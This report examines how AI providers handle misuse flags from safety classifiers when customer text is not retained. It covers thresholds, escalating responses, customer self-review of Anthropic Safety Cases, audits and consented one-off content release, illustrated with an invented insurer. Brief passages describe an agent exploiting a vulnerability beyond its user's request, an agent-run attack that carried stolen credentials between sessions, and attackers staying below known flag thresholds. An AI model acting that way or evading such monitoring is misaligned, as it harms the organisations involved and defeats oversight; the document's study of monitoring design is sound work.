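The same flag can call for different responses at two companies if misuse is more common at one of them. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability for a different base rate, by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A flag with a 62% chance of being right at Northmere would have about a 25% chance at an otherwise identical company with a fifth as much misuse. If the review misses 30% of misuse, the provider would suspend Northmere and ask the other company about the flag.

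Elkan's adjustment assumes that only the rate of misuse differs between the two settings, and that permitted requests look the same in both. A vaccine maker may have less misuse than an insurer, and its permitted requests may look much more like misuse. Both differences make a biology flag on its account less likely to be right, so correcting only for the base rate would still overestimate that likelihood.

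Providers can also vet customers before any flag arises. OpenAI lets eligible biology researchers at approved organisations apply for Trusted Access. Anthropic gives some users models whose output is not restricted by its weapons-related classifiers. Systems that automatically change their sensitivity according to context and user history are less established, and the Frontier Model Forum lists them as a research direction.

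### Waiting for flags to accumulate

A provider can wait until an account has several flags instead of judging each one separately. Apple worked out such a threshold in unusual detail for a child-safety system that it announced in 2021 and later abandoned. Each device would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, with a database of known child abuse images (Apple, 2021). The comparison used perceptual hashes, which are codes designed to match even if someone has resized or cropped a picture.

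The device would attach an encrypted match result to each photo. Apple's servers could not open any of these results until an account had about 30 matches, and then could open only the matching ones, each with a low-resolution copy of the photo. Human reviewers would check the copies before Apple disabled the account and reported it.

To choose the threshold, Apple compared 100 million photos that contained no abuse with the database and found three false matches. It then assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and a photo library larger than any it stored. On those assumptions, it set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

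If errors are independent, n photos with an error rate of f will produce n × f false matches on average, and the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of reaching 30. At one error in a million, a library could hold more than five million photos before that chance reached one in a trillion. For 100,000 photos, the chance would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. No real system is that reliable, so a figure this small mainly shows how much the result depends on assuming independence.

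The same method seems suited to AI misuse. Suppose a team sends 10,000 permitted requests a month to a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05%. The team will get five false flags a month on average, and 15 or more in only about one month in 4,400. A provider might reasonably conclude that 15 flags in a month indicate misuse.

A biology team at a hypothetical vaccine maker, with the same volume but a false positive rate of 0.5%, would get about 50 false flags a month and exceed the threshold almost every month without doing anything wrong. Open Privacy, a Canadian privacy research group, raised a similar problem with Apple's design. Outsiders knew almost nothing about the photos Apple had tested, and the hash might have worked less well on some kinds of images, which would have given some people's libraries a far higher error rate than the average.

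### Scaling the count

A fixed count also fails for large customers. Northmere, an invented customer, sends a million requests a month and gets about 500 false flags, so it would reach 15 within the first day. Multiplying the threshold by a hundred to match the volume would be too lenient, because Northmere could then have nearly a thousand true flags a month before reaching the limit of 1,500. Random variation in a count grows only with the square root of its average, so a limit of about 580 would be as strict for Northmere as 15 is for the small team.

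Even a threshold of 580 would not catch Northmere's actual misuse. The account has 18 true flags a month, too few to stand out when the number of false flags typically varies by about 22 through chance alone.

Counting flags by user works better. Suppose Northmere's requests come equally from 1,000 employees. Each employee would get half a false flag a month on average. A limit of five would pick out about one innocent employee every six months, while a thief whose requests caused all 18 true flags would exceed it immediately.

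A provider can count this way only if the customer tells it which requests come from the same end user. OpenAI asks business customers to send a "safety identifier" for each end user, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for everyone else. The identifier could be a code that only the customer can connect to a name.

This method also picks out Northmere's engineer. If the classifier flagged 20 of her 40 requests, she would be as conspicuous as the thief.

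### Errors with a common cause

The engineer's 20 flags are not 20 separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one authorised test of one login page.

Whether flags are independent can change the provider's decision. Suppose one session in 50,000 is misuse and an independent flag multiplies the odds by 1,800, as in the earlier calculation. One flag raises the probability of misuse to 3.5%, and two independent flags raise it to about 98%. With Northmere's costs and a perfect review, the provider would ask after the first flag and suspend after the second. But if the second flag would repeat any mistake in the first, the probability stays at 3.5%, and a suspension would almost certainly be wrong.

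Many misreadings can also have the same cause. If a Northmere claims tool pasted the same paragraph about hacked laptops into every request, and the classifier misread that paragraph, the result could be hundreds of false flags in a night. Raising the threshold from 15 to 150 would only delay the wrong decision by a few hours.

Apple planned for one version of this problem, in which someone alters harmless pictures to match the database and sends a victim enough of them to pass the threshold. According to the technology blog Educated Guesswork, Apple intended to check matches with a second, independent hash before its reviewers saw anything. A second classifier would help less with authorised security tests, because it would probably flag most of them again.

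The monitoring software could report how varied the flags are. Because it can read the text, it could group near-identical requests and report that 300 flags came from one paragraph, without revealing the paragraph. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentions such a measure. Grouping requests this way would identify the error in the claims tool, but perhaps not the engineer's case, since she might try many different attacks on the same page.

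In Apple's design, reaching the threshold allowed people to review the images before any penalty. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's staff cannot read the text even after a threshold is reached. A count alone would therefore be a reasonable basis for asking the customer, but a much weaker one for suspension.

### A ladder of responses

Providers have more options than asking and suspending. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically use escalating responses, with stronger ones for more severe threats. OpenAI also considers legal requirements and past or repeated violations. It would also be sensible to consider how fully the provider could undo each response.

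| Response | Harm if the flag is wrong | What the provider can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or withhold one answer | A short interruption | Nearly everything |
| Ask or warn the customer | Staff time and some worry | The warning, but not the time spent |
| Pause one user | One person's work stops | Access, but not a missed deadline |
| Pause a whole organisation | Products and staff work may stop | Access, but perhaps not lost business |
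| Close the account permanently | The customer has to replace the service | Very little once the customer has moved |
| Report the customer to the police | An investigation of innocent people | Almost nothing |

A cheap, reversible step needs less evidence. If a step costs c when the flag is wrong and prevents a share a of the harm when it is right, it is better than doing nothing when

p > c / (c + a × C_fn)

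Suppose pausing one Northmere user for a day costs 2 if the flag is wrong and prevents half the harm if it is right. The threshold for a pause is then 2/102, or about 2%, compared with 20% for suspending the company. Above 2%, the provider still has to compare a pause with the other steps, since one of them may be better.

OpenAI's published procedures include many of these steps. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes the lowest, an extra automated check that can delay or withhold an answer. OpenAI says that a notice about the check does not by itself mean that it has found a violation.

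OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the next steps for GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. For some violations, OpenAI may permanently close the account if the customer does not correct the problem by the warning's deadline.

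OpenAI's cybersecurity rules for customers without ZDR also show how to limit a pause. When suspicious activity exceeds its thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for just the affected user if the customer sends user identifiers. Otherwise, it may revoke access for the whole organisation. If a similar rule applied to Northmere, sending identifiers could mean that a false positive stops one engineer's work for an evening instead of stopping work across the company.

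A provider can also reduce a customer's privacy instead of cutting off access. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. After giving written notice, it may retain content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Withdrawing zero data retention (ZDR) could be a much lighter penalty than suspension, but it has two drawbacks. OpenAI gives notice in advance, so it would probably see only traffic sent after the change, and a misuser who heard about it could stop. A reviewer might also read a confidential document, and restoring ZDR afterwards would not undo that. For this reason, a hospital or law firm might prefer a short suspension.

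### Whether catastrophic risks justify acting first

Someone worried about biological weapons may find these steps far too slow, because waiting a week for a customer to answer an email looks reckless if one missed case could contribute to thousands of deaths.

The cost rule partly supports this view. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 million and one missed case in a thousand would lead to it. The expected cost of missing a case is then 100,000 instead of 200, and the threshold for suspension falls from 20% to 0.05%. A flag with a 3.5% chance of being right is far above that threshold. Acting on a risk this large should not require misuse to be likely.

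However, a provider that acts before it has an answer can pause access while it asks, instead of suspending it outright. Suppose the pause prevents all harm in the meantime but causes a loss of 10 if the use was permitted. With a perfect review and a 3.5% chance of misuse, the expected loss is about 15, compared with 48 for an outright suspension. Asking while leaving access open would have an expected loss of about 40, even if only 1% of the harm could occur before the answer came.

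The 3.5% figure assumes that one request in 50,000 is misuse, but attempts to build biological weapons are presumably much rarer. At one request in ten million, the same flag would have only about a 0.02% chance of being right, which is below even the catastrophic threshold. Pausing while asking would still be the best choice, but only narrowly, with an expected loss of about 15, compared with about 18 for ignoring the flag and about 50 for suspending.

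Ending the pause is harder. If Northmere wrongly clears 30% of real misuse, its assurance lowers the probability of misuse only from 3.5% to about 1.1%, which is still about 20 times the catastrophic threshold. The provider could safely rely on Northmere's review alone only if it missed less than about 1.4% of real cases. For flags this serious, the provider needs evidence that does not depend entirely on the customer's judgement.

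Pausing on every flag would also be unworkable for the people most likely to trigger false ones. The vaccine maker's team, with 50 false flags a month, would be locked out most of the time. Its work might prevent deaths, so the harm from a wrongful pause could be far greater than 10. Vetting such customers in advance protects better than pausing them repeatedly.

Blocking individual answers avoids some of this difficulty because it prevents the immediate harm and leaves the account open. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 combined classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time with more powerful ones that look afterwards for attempts to defeat the safeguards. Blocking works less well when each request looks harmless and only the pattern is dangerous, because the user already has the answers by the time the software recognises the pattern.

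The objection is therefore a reason not to leave access open while waiting, but it does not justify immediate suspension over a single flag. OpenAI's published procedure for GPT-5 seems consistent with this. Its checks aim to stop hazardous information, but under the procedure OpenAI ends access only after repeated high-risk requests and a warning. OpenAI promises warnings for only some violations, so it may act faster in an extreme case.

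### What providers publish

Providers publish more about the steps they take than about the thresholds that trigger them. OpenAI refers to "high thresholds" and "defined thresholds" without giving a score or a count. The usual seven days is the only figure in the procedures described here. AWS says that its classifiers assign a confidence level to each type of harm, but it doesn't say which level leads to a question or a suspension. Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) gives no thresholds.

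An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, which is a reason to keep it secret. Apple nevertheless planned to publish its threshold for each version of its software and let users check it on their devices. This was safer for Apple than it would be for an AI provider because neither the device nor, below the threshold, Apple's servers could count an account's matches. Someone who knew that the threshold was 30 could not have tracked their matches, although they could have stayed below it by keeping fewer than 30 illegal images in iCloud. Users of an AI model see refusals and errors, which would help them work out how close they were to a published threshold.

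This argument applies to scores and counts, but much less to deadlines. A provider could announce how long a customer has to reply, and whether a high-severity flag pauses one user or the whole company, without helping attackers much. Northmere could then have someone read the account's email on evenings when its engineer is testing.

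## Having the customer review its own flags

When a flag reaches Northmere, the fictional insurer, someone there has to investigate and reply to the provider. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is the clearest public example of a system that depends on this kind of customer review.

### Anthropic's Safety Case workflow

The customer has to collect each Safety Case, Anthropic's record of a flag, so a new one may go unnoticed for days. Abdullahi therefore advises companies to decide where new cases will go before they send real traffic through the system. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for developers, a company could send each case to an existing ticket queue and have a team review the transcripts and respond within seven calendar days.

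The seven days are probably Anthropic's deadline, although Abdullahi mentions them only as part of this advice. They include weekends, so if a case arrived at Northmere on a Friday evening before a public holiday, its staff would have four working days left.

Some customers, such as those using Amazon's Bedrock service, may have to report their conclusions to the company hosting the model instead of its developer, perhaps on a different timetable. Amazon runs the safeguards on Bedrock, and AWS says that it does not share the text it retains with the models' developers.

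Press accounts of the November beta don't list the conclusions that Anthropic accepts or explain what the company does if a customer never replies or if it doubts the reply. According to Metz, the customer "can decide how to respond" to an alert, which probably refers to what the customer does about its own staff and systems. Anthropic's documentation on data retention doesn't describe Safety Cases.

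If Northmere stayed silent, Anthropic could still restrict the account based on its own alert. If Northmere replied that the flag was wrong and Anthropic disagreed, Anthropic could not check the transcripts without Northmere's consent. A customer should ask for its contract to cover both situations, especially since Exame notes that the system may change during the beta.

Some work will never produce a Safety Case. EFS covers requests sent through Anthropic's main programming interface from a workspace (a separately managed part of an account) that the customer has set up for EFS. Abdullahi reports that EFS excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A hospital could therefore have a good review procedure and still receive no cases from its most sensitive workspace.

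### From the alert to the report

Northmere should first preserve the evidence. The stored records may last only 30 days, so if the pattern in question began 26 days ago, the oldest records could expire four days into a seven-day review. Northmere should copy the sealed records, its own logs and its sign-in history to a place where neither the engineer nor her colleagues can change them. It also has to keep the encryption keys, because nobody can open the sealed records without them.

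The team also needs a copy it can read, since the customer's staff reportedly cannot read the sealed records. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports telemetry, a running record of requests, to a logging service the customer chooses. The export can apparently include content, because the only customers the documentation mentions limiting to metadata are those under Anthropic's health privacy arrangement. Anthropic normally stores transcripts of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, for six years, but it doesn't capture sessions on users' own machines when zero data retention (ZDR) applies to them. Northmere therefore has to set up its own logging before the first flag.

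Next, the reviewers find out who or what sent the requests. This is easy if each employee has a separate access key and much harder if a thousand people share one. The sender may be an AI agent. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database, though its user never asked it to. If an agent sent the requests, the reviewers need to know what its user asked for and which tools it could use.

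The customer's reviewers may have to trace activity across several agents. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A reviewer who read only one of those agents' transcripts might see only a harmless-looking part of the operation.

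The reviewers can then check the engineer's authorisation. They should compare the letter's date, targets and permitted methods with each of her requests. If 38 of her 40 requests concerned Northmere's claims website and two concerned a supplier's, the letter would cover only the 38. A letter written after the flag is much weaker evidence than one already on file.

A valid letter doesn't rule out theft, because a thief could use the engineer's key during the weeks she is testing. The reviewers should compare network addresses, devices and working hours, and ask her which requests she remembers sending. They should phone her, since a thief might be reading her email. On Bedrock, AWS's monitoring service GuardDuty can detect suspicious activity, such as a user signing in from a new location and removing a company's restrictions on its models. If the signs point to theft, Northmere should cancel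 the key at once and finish the review afterwards.

Someone outside the engineer's team then decides. Many companies would have to rearrange who reviews flags, because security testers often work in the same department that receives security alerts. In Northmere's case, the engineer's own manager might otherwise close the flag. A compliance officer could make the decision with technical help from someone who had no part in the test.

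### The conclusions a review can reach

If the customer reports only "false positive", the provider can't tell whether the classifier misread harmless text or correctly recognised an authorised attack. The following dispositions, the conclusions that close a flag, would distinguish the two cases.

| Disposition | Did the rules allow the use? | What the customer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier error | Yes | Fixes any tool that keeps sending the misread text |
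| Authorised use | Yes, if the provider's rules allow it too | Files the permission with the case |
| Misuse by a user | No | Restricts the user and investigates |
| Stolen credentials | No, but an outsider was responsible | Cancels the key and looks for other damage |
| Agent exceeded its instructions | No, though perhaps nobody intended it | Stops the agent and limits its tools |
| Unresolved | Unknown | Tells the provider which evidence is missing |

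An "unresolved" option is useful because logs are often incomplete. A reviewer who can choose only between misuse and a false positive will be tempted to clear a colleague whenever there isn't enough evidence to decide.

"Authorised use" is the easiest to misapply. Northmere can authorise an attack on its own website, but it can't waive the provider's rules. If those rules prohibited that kind of attack, the flag would be correct even though the engineer's letter showed that she had acted honestly towards her employer. The provider decides whether its rules allow what happened, even when it relies on the customer, who is the better judge of the facts.

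### A chemist's toxicity query

Suppose a drug company is developing a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Several approved Alzheimer's drugs work by inhibiting the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, and nerve agents kill by inhibiting the same enzyme much more powerfully. One of the company's chemists describes 30 candidate compounds to Claude and asks which would be the most toxic to people. The company then receives a Safety Case with the category "chemical weapons" and one transcript identifier.

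The chemist wants the answer so that the company can drop the dangerous compounds. Someone planning a poisoning might ask the same question, so a reviewer may not be able to clear her from the transcript alone.

The best evidence is a project record that existed before the flag. If the company's electronic laboratory notebook lists the same 30 compounds in entries dated three weeks earlier, the chemist can't have invented the project as an excuse. Her purpose is fairly clear if she then asked how to make the compounds safer and the team removed the six worst from its testing plan. If she had instead asked how to make the most toxic one in quantity, the notebook would no longer be enough to clear the flag.

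The reviewers also confirm that she signed in from her usual laptop. A toxicologist from another project reads the transcript and agrees that the question is normal at this stage of drug development. Her job title adds little to this evidence. It makes an innocent reason for her question more likely, but a trained chemist is better able than most people to misuse the answer.

The company can then close the case as authorised use. Its report could contain the following.

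| Part of the report | What the provider receives | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The case identifier | The transcript |
| Disposition | Authorised use | The disease, the compounds and the question |
| Grounds | A reviewer read the whole transcript, and a dated project record predates the flag | The notebook entries |
| Credentials | No sign of theft | Sign-in records and the chemist's name |
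| Decision-maker | A name, a role and a statement that this person does not work on the project | The names of everyone else involved |
| Evidence file | A hash of the file | The file |

Customers who explain flags in a free-text box could disclose confidential information to the provider. Even a harmless-sounding explanation like "Routine screening for our new Alzheimer's drug" reveals what the company is working on. It is safer to offer fixed options and allow free text only when none of them fits.

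The hash is a short code calculated from the evidence file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. An auditor who opens the file a year later can recalculate the hash to see whether anyone has edited the file since the report. The company should add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash, because otherwise an outsider who guessed the contents of a short file could check the guess against the hash. The hash can't show whether the company told the truth in the file.

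### Why customers should do the review

In the chemist's case, a reviewer at the provider who read the transcript would have seen a question about toxicity with no explanation. The evidence that settled the case was in the customer's notebook, testing plan and sign-in records. Review by the provider is therefore less reliable than it may sound, even when the provider can read the whole transcript.

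Regulated companies told Anthropic that they wanted to review their own flags because of confidentiality. Rules limit who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports and non-public information, and these companies already have staff with the training and clearance to handle them. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and showing them to an outsider can forfeit that protection. A law firm that lets a provider's reviewer open a client's file might later have to argue in court that the file is still privileged. The firm avoids this problem if one of its own lawyers opens the file, as long as that lawyer is allowed to work on the client's matters.

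The customer can also do more than the provider about a real problem. It can interview the engineer, cancel her key or change an agent's tools, while the provider can do little except restrict access to its models. Large companies already monitor their staff for misconduct, so for many of them AI flags would be one more source of alerts to review.

### Why customers may get it wrong

A customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement praised having "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". The main objection to customer review is that a customer with this control has an incentive to clear flags. Confirming misuse may cause a company to lose access to a model it relies on, upset a valued employee or create a document that a regulator will later ask for, while clearing the flag probably ends the matter.

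Most wrong clearances would probably be honest mistakes. A manager who has worked with the engineer for ten years and has a deadline tomorrow may be biased toward believing her explanation without noticing it.

The reviewer may also be the person who misused the model. People who run a company's security systems know how its monitoring works and can often delete its logs. A member of Northmere's security team who misused the model could receive the case, clear it and destroy the evidence. When Anthropic's own staff review conversations under its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic records every access in a log that they cannot alter. Customers would be wise to keep the same kind of log for their own reviewers.

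Small companies have a more basic difficulty, which is that they may have nobody independent to review a flag. Under EFS, customers have to run their own storage, encryption, access controls and investigations. In a start-up with ten employees, one person may do all of that and also write most of the software, and that person may be the one who triggered the flag. The start-up could hire a security company or a law firm, the cost of which a later section considers, but it would then be showing its text to an outsider, though one it had chosen.

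### When the customer is a reseller

Many companies use a model only through another company's product. Suppose Northmere bought an assistant for its claims handlers from a software company, which bought access to Claude. A flag on a claims handler's request might reach the software company, which knows nothing about the claim and may have promised Northmere never to read its data.

Statements from two companies in Anthropic's announcement suggest different ways to arrange this. Snowflake, which hosts data for other businesses, said that data would stay in its customers' environment under keys they control. Only the end customer could then review a flag. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, said that "customer data and identities never leave our side". Cognition would then hold the logs and could review flags itself if its customer contracts allowed it. Anthropic said in September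 that it was still working to support third-party products whose own customers were eligible for EFS.

If only the end customer, here Northmere, can read the text, the reseller forwards the case to it using a list that links transcript identifiers to customers. Northmere reviews the case and returns a disposition, which the reseller passes on to the provider. The two organisations share the seven days, so if the reseller takes three days to forward a case, Northmere has four left.

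The reseller also has an interest in the answer, because it may lose a customer by reporting misuse. But if it protects a customer that is misusing the service, the provider may cut off the reseller's whole service, including hundreds of customers who did nothing wrong. The contract should let the reseller pause any customer that ignores a case. The reseller should also count each customer's flags and clearances, which it can do without reading any text, and look more closely at any customer that clears far more flags than similar businesses do.

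If the provider knew which end customer was responsible, it could avoid punishing the others. Anthropic lets companies create "user profiles", which hold information about their end customers but no prompts or outputs. Profiles fall outside zero data retention (ZDR), so Anthropic keeps them until the company deletes them. A reseller that has promised to keep its customers' identities private may have to choose between that promise and a more precise response to flags.

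### Testing the remedies

The most obvious safeguard is to have a second person check every clearance. Suppose a reviewer is checking the invented Northmere's flags with a 62% chance of being right, and wrongly clears 30% of real misuse. If a second reviewer also missed 30%, and the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss 9%. Including the second reviewer's time, the expected loss from asking the customer would fall from 42 to about 19, the same as from suspending the account immediately.

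That estimate is optimistic, because two employees of the same company have the same reasons to hope the flag is wrong. The second reviewer should at least report to a different manager. Separating their duties works better against a culprit in the security team, who would need an accomplice or a way to deceive a colleague.

A signed statement takes almost no effort, makes a named person responsible, and makes a false clearance harder to excuse later as a misunderstanding. But it deters lying only if signers think they might be caught, so it needs to be backed by an audit.

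Economists have studied whom to audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed agreements in which only one party sees an outcome and the other has to pay to check it. In the usual example, a lender has reason to inspect a borrower's accounts only if the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full. Townsend also found that checking at random can be better than checking by a fixed rule.

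For AI flags, this suggests auditing reports that favour the customer and mostly accepting admissions of misuse. Reports of "authorised use" and "classifier error" favour the customer, and so do reports of "stolen credentials", which blame an outsider. If the provider audited only reports of no misuse, customers could claim stolen credentials to avoid an audit. The provider can partly check a claim of theft against its own records of network addresses and usage, without reading any text. Checking the other claims requires reading the transcript, which an outside auditor could do under a duty of confidentiality if the provider can't. The provider should have a say in choosing the auditor, because an auditor paid by the customer might want to please the customer.

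In Kaplow and Shavell's model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), an offender who reports a violation pays the average penalty for people who hide the same violation, counting those who escape. Confessing is then no worse than hiding, so people confess and deterrence doesn't weaken. The authorities also save the cost of investigating those who confess.

Let a be the share of favourable reports that an auditor checks, P the penalty to the customer for a false one, and s what the customer loses by admitting misuse. If audits always find the truth, hiding misuse costs the customer a × P on average, so it does better to admit misuse when

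a > s / P

Suppose the provider punishes a false report with a suspension that costs Northmere 40 in lost work. If it responds to an admission by pausing one user for a day, at a cost of 2, it needs to audit only slightly more than 5% of favourable reports to make honesty the better choice for Northmere. If it suspends the whole company for an admission too, Northmere gains nothing by admitting the misuse, even if every report is audited. A provider that wants candid answers therefore has to respond much more mildly to admitted misuse than to hidden misuse.

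Random audits also reveal careless reviewers. After a second automated check, Northmere would have about 16 true flags and 10 false ones a month. A reviewer who missed 30% of the true flags would clear about 5 of them along with the 10 false ones. An auditor who checked 4 of those 15 cleared flags at random would find at least one mistake about 85% of the time.

Showing that a reviewer is good would take longer. The provider and a senior manager at Northmere could agree to plant fake misuse in the logs and see whether the reviewers recognise it, much as airports test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons. If the reviewers caught all of 26 planted cases, the provider could be 95% confident that they missed less than about 11% of real ones, which is the highest miss rate it can accept when the chance of misuse is 62%. For catastrophic misuse, where the limit was about 1.4%, the reviewers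 would have to catch more than 200 in a row. Few customers would take that many tests, so the provider should not rely on customer review alone for flags of catastrophic misuse.

Heavy penalties can also harm innocent employees. Suppose the auditor checks a quarter of Northmere's favourable reports and the provider imposes the penalty of 40 for honest mistakes as well as lies. Clearing a flag that has a 20% chance of being real then costs Northmere an average of 0.2 × 0.25 × 40, or 2, which is the same as the cost of reporting the engineer for misuse. If the chance is above 20%, the company would save money by reporting the engineer, even when it believes the engineer is probably innocent. The provider can reduce this risk by penalising only altered files and clearances that nobody seriously investigated, and by accepting "unresolved" as an answer.

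Fining the company does little to deter a reviewer who is guilty of the misuse, because that person is more worried about losing their job or going to prison. In that case, separating duties and protecting the logs matter more than the size of the fine.

### How banks ask each other about payments

Banks have a similar problem when they move money for one another. A small bank that can't make dollar payments itself may send them through a larger one, its correspondent. The larger bank's software may flag a payment from one of the small bank's customers, whom the larger bank doesn't know. The larger bank then sends the small bank a request for information, perhaps asking who the customer is and what the payment was for. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, has published guidance on these requests.

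The small bank answers from its own records or asks its customer. If the larger bank doubts the answer, it can ask again, refuse later payments, end the relationship or report its suspicions to the authorities.

This is a well-established example of one company relying on another to explain a flag, and it works partly because the requests can be specific. The larger bank can see the date, amount and names on the payment, so it can ask about exactly what concerns it. A provider that sees only the labels "offensive cyber" and "high" can ask little more than "what happened?" Its monitoring software could help by adding questions that don't reveal the text, such as whether the target belonged to the customer.

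The small bank also has stronger reasons than Northmere to be truthful. It has a licence, and supervisors inspect how well it checks its customers. As an insurer, Northmere has supervisors too, but they are unlikely to examine how it answers an AI company's questions. So the provider's contract and audits would have to supply much of the outside pressure that makes banks' answers credible.

### When the flagged employee decides

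Data-loss prevention tools look for confidential information leaving a company, such as a spreadsheet of card numbers attached to an email. An administrator can set up Microsoft's version, Purview, to block the email but let the employee override the block by giving a business reason or reporting a false positive. The email can then go out immediately, and Purview records the override for administrators to examine later.

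Letting the flagged person decide makes sense because these tools mostly address carelessness. Most people who send card numbers to the wrong place do so by mistake, and a warning is enough to make them stop and check. The employee also knows at once whether the numbers are real or come from a training exercise. A thief can enter a false explanation, but it stays in writing alongside a record of the email.

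The same approach could work for mild AI flags. Northmere's claims handler, who was wrongly flagged for pasting in an account of a hacked laptop, could explain the flag in one sentence, and the company could check a sample of such explanations each month. This would leave the security team more time for serious cases. In a case like the engineer's, her explanation should go into the evidence file on the first day, and someone else should decide whether it is true.

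## Releasing the flagged content once, with consent

Suppose a compliance officer at Northmere, the invented insurer, reports that the engineer's 40 requests were authorised, but the provider still has doubts. In the earlier calculation, Northmere's reviewers cleared 30% of real misuse. A flag that began with a 62% chance of being correct therefore still has a 33% chance after Northmere clears it, which is above the 20% threshold where suspending the account becomes better than ignoring the flag.

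The provider could then ask for a one-off content release, in which the customer consents to show the provider or a third party only the content behind one flag. OpenAI invites customers to share content this way, but its announcement doesn't describe a procedure.

Suppose a release always settles the question and costs 10, twice as much as Northmere's own review, because lawyers have to read the text first. At a 33% chance of misuse, suspending would cost about 34 and ignoring the flag about 66, so a release is well worth requesting. If the chance of misuse starts at 14%, it falls to about 4.7% once Northmere clears the flag. Ignoring the flag would then cost about 9, slightly less than a release. Providers should therefore request releases only for the few flags that still look serious after the customer's review.

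### The steps of a release

The provider begins with a written request. For the invented Northmere, it might look like this.

| Part of the request | Contents |
|---|---|
| Flag | The case number, date and category |
| Question | Did these requests target only systems that the engineer had permission to test? |
| Scope | The 40 flagged exchanges, the ten before and after them, and the letter of permission |
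| Redaction | Policyholders' names, passwords and access keys |
| Reviewers | Two named security specialists who do not build or sell models |
| Time limit | Three working days to answer, then four hours of access |
| Log | Who opened which exchange and when, in a record that Northmere can read and the reviewers cannot alter |
| Deletion | Within a day of the decision, including notes and backups |
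| Other uses | None |

Someone at Northmere outside the engineer's team then approves, narrows or refuses the request. If Northmere agrees, its staff prepare a redacted copy, and the named reviewers read it and record their answer to the question. The provider then ends the reviewers' access, deletes the text and sends Northmere the log.

The flag needs an identifier that both sides recognise. A request to an Anthropic customer could use the transcript identifiers in the Safety Case. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Retrieve a safety alert* describes alerts with an identifier, a time and a type such as "potentially unintended data access". The page doesn't mention Private Safety Processing, whose flags may use another format.

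A specific question makes it easier to limit the scope of the release. If the provider only needs to know whose website the engineer attacked, it doesn't need a month of her other work. But too narrow a scope can hurt an innocent customer, because the engineer may have described the test in the exchange just before the first flagged one.

The ban on other uses should cover both training models or classifiers on the text and searching it for unrelated breaches. Few customers would agree to a release if a reviewer could look for something else to punish. But providers are unlikely to promise to ignore a plan to kill someone, so the agreement could make an exception for imminent danger to life.

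Deletion also needs its own clause, so that a four-hour release doesn't fall under, for example, Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged content. The provider can keep its decision and a general statement of its reasons. A customer who later appeals can release the text again from their own copy.

### One-time access at Microsoft and Google

Cloud companies already use similar procedures when an engineer needs to see a customer's data to fix a fault. Microsoft has one called Customer Lockbox for services including email, document storage and its Copilot assistant. The engineer's request lists the customer's name, the support case number, the service concerned, when access would start and how long it would last. A Microsoft manager has to approve the request before the customer sees it.

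Microsoft then emails the customer's chosen approvers. If nobody approves within 12 hours, the request expires. If someone approves, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, and Microsoft logs both the approval and the engineer's actions. In a different Microsoft lockbox, access lasts a fixed eight hours.

Requests in Google's version, Access Approval, also list the country where the Google employee has a permanent desk and the country where the employee is at the time, according to Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*. The sample request in that document would expire after about five days. Google Cloud treats a request as dismissed after 14 days without activity. The customer can withdraw an approval at any time, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*.

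In both systems silence means no. AI providers should copy this rule, since an email that nobody read is not consent.

Both companies also guard against forged requests, because a thief could pose as the provider and email a customer asking for its most sensitive text. Microsoft's emails contain no sign-in link, so an approver can distrust any message that has one. Google signs each request cryptographically. An AI provider could put its requests in the customer's account console and use email only to announce them.

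Under Google's rules on scope, a customer that approves access to a storage folder also approves access to every file in it, which can be more than it intended. Northmere should therefore approve a list of transcripts rather than the folder that contains them.

Both systems allow some access without the customer's approval. Google can approve its own requests to deal with an urgent outage or a legal demand, though it logs these approvals and disables automatic approval for some European customers. Microsoft warns that Customer Lockbox doesn't protect against demands for data from the police or other third parties. This is a strong reason for AI providers to delete flagged text quickly, because a court can't order a provider to hand over text it no longer has.

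### Proving that the text is the flagged text

Engineers at Microsoft and Google open the original data on their own company's servers, but an AI provider that kept nothing has to rely on a copy from a customer that may have something to hide. Northmere could change "find a way past the login page" to "explain how to protect the login page", and the provider would have no original to compare it with. For the same reason, an honest customer can't prove that it changed nothing.

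A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. It is a short code calculated from a text that can later be used to check that the text hasn't changed, but doesn't reveal what it says. The monitoring software can still read the text when it raises a flag, so it generates a long random number, joins it to the text and calculates a hash of the two, as the drug company did with its evidence file. The provider keeps this hash, and the customer keeps the text and the random number.

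Here is an example with invented codes, shortened to four characters.

| Step | Text | Random number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software raises the flag | Find a way past the login page | 9f3c | b71e |
| Northmere releases the true text | Find a way past the login page | 9f3c | b71e |
| Northmere releases an altered text | Explain how to protect the login page | 9f3c | 20d8 |

The provider recalculates the code from whatever Northmere releases. If the result is b71e, the text is the one that the software flagged.

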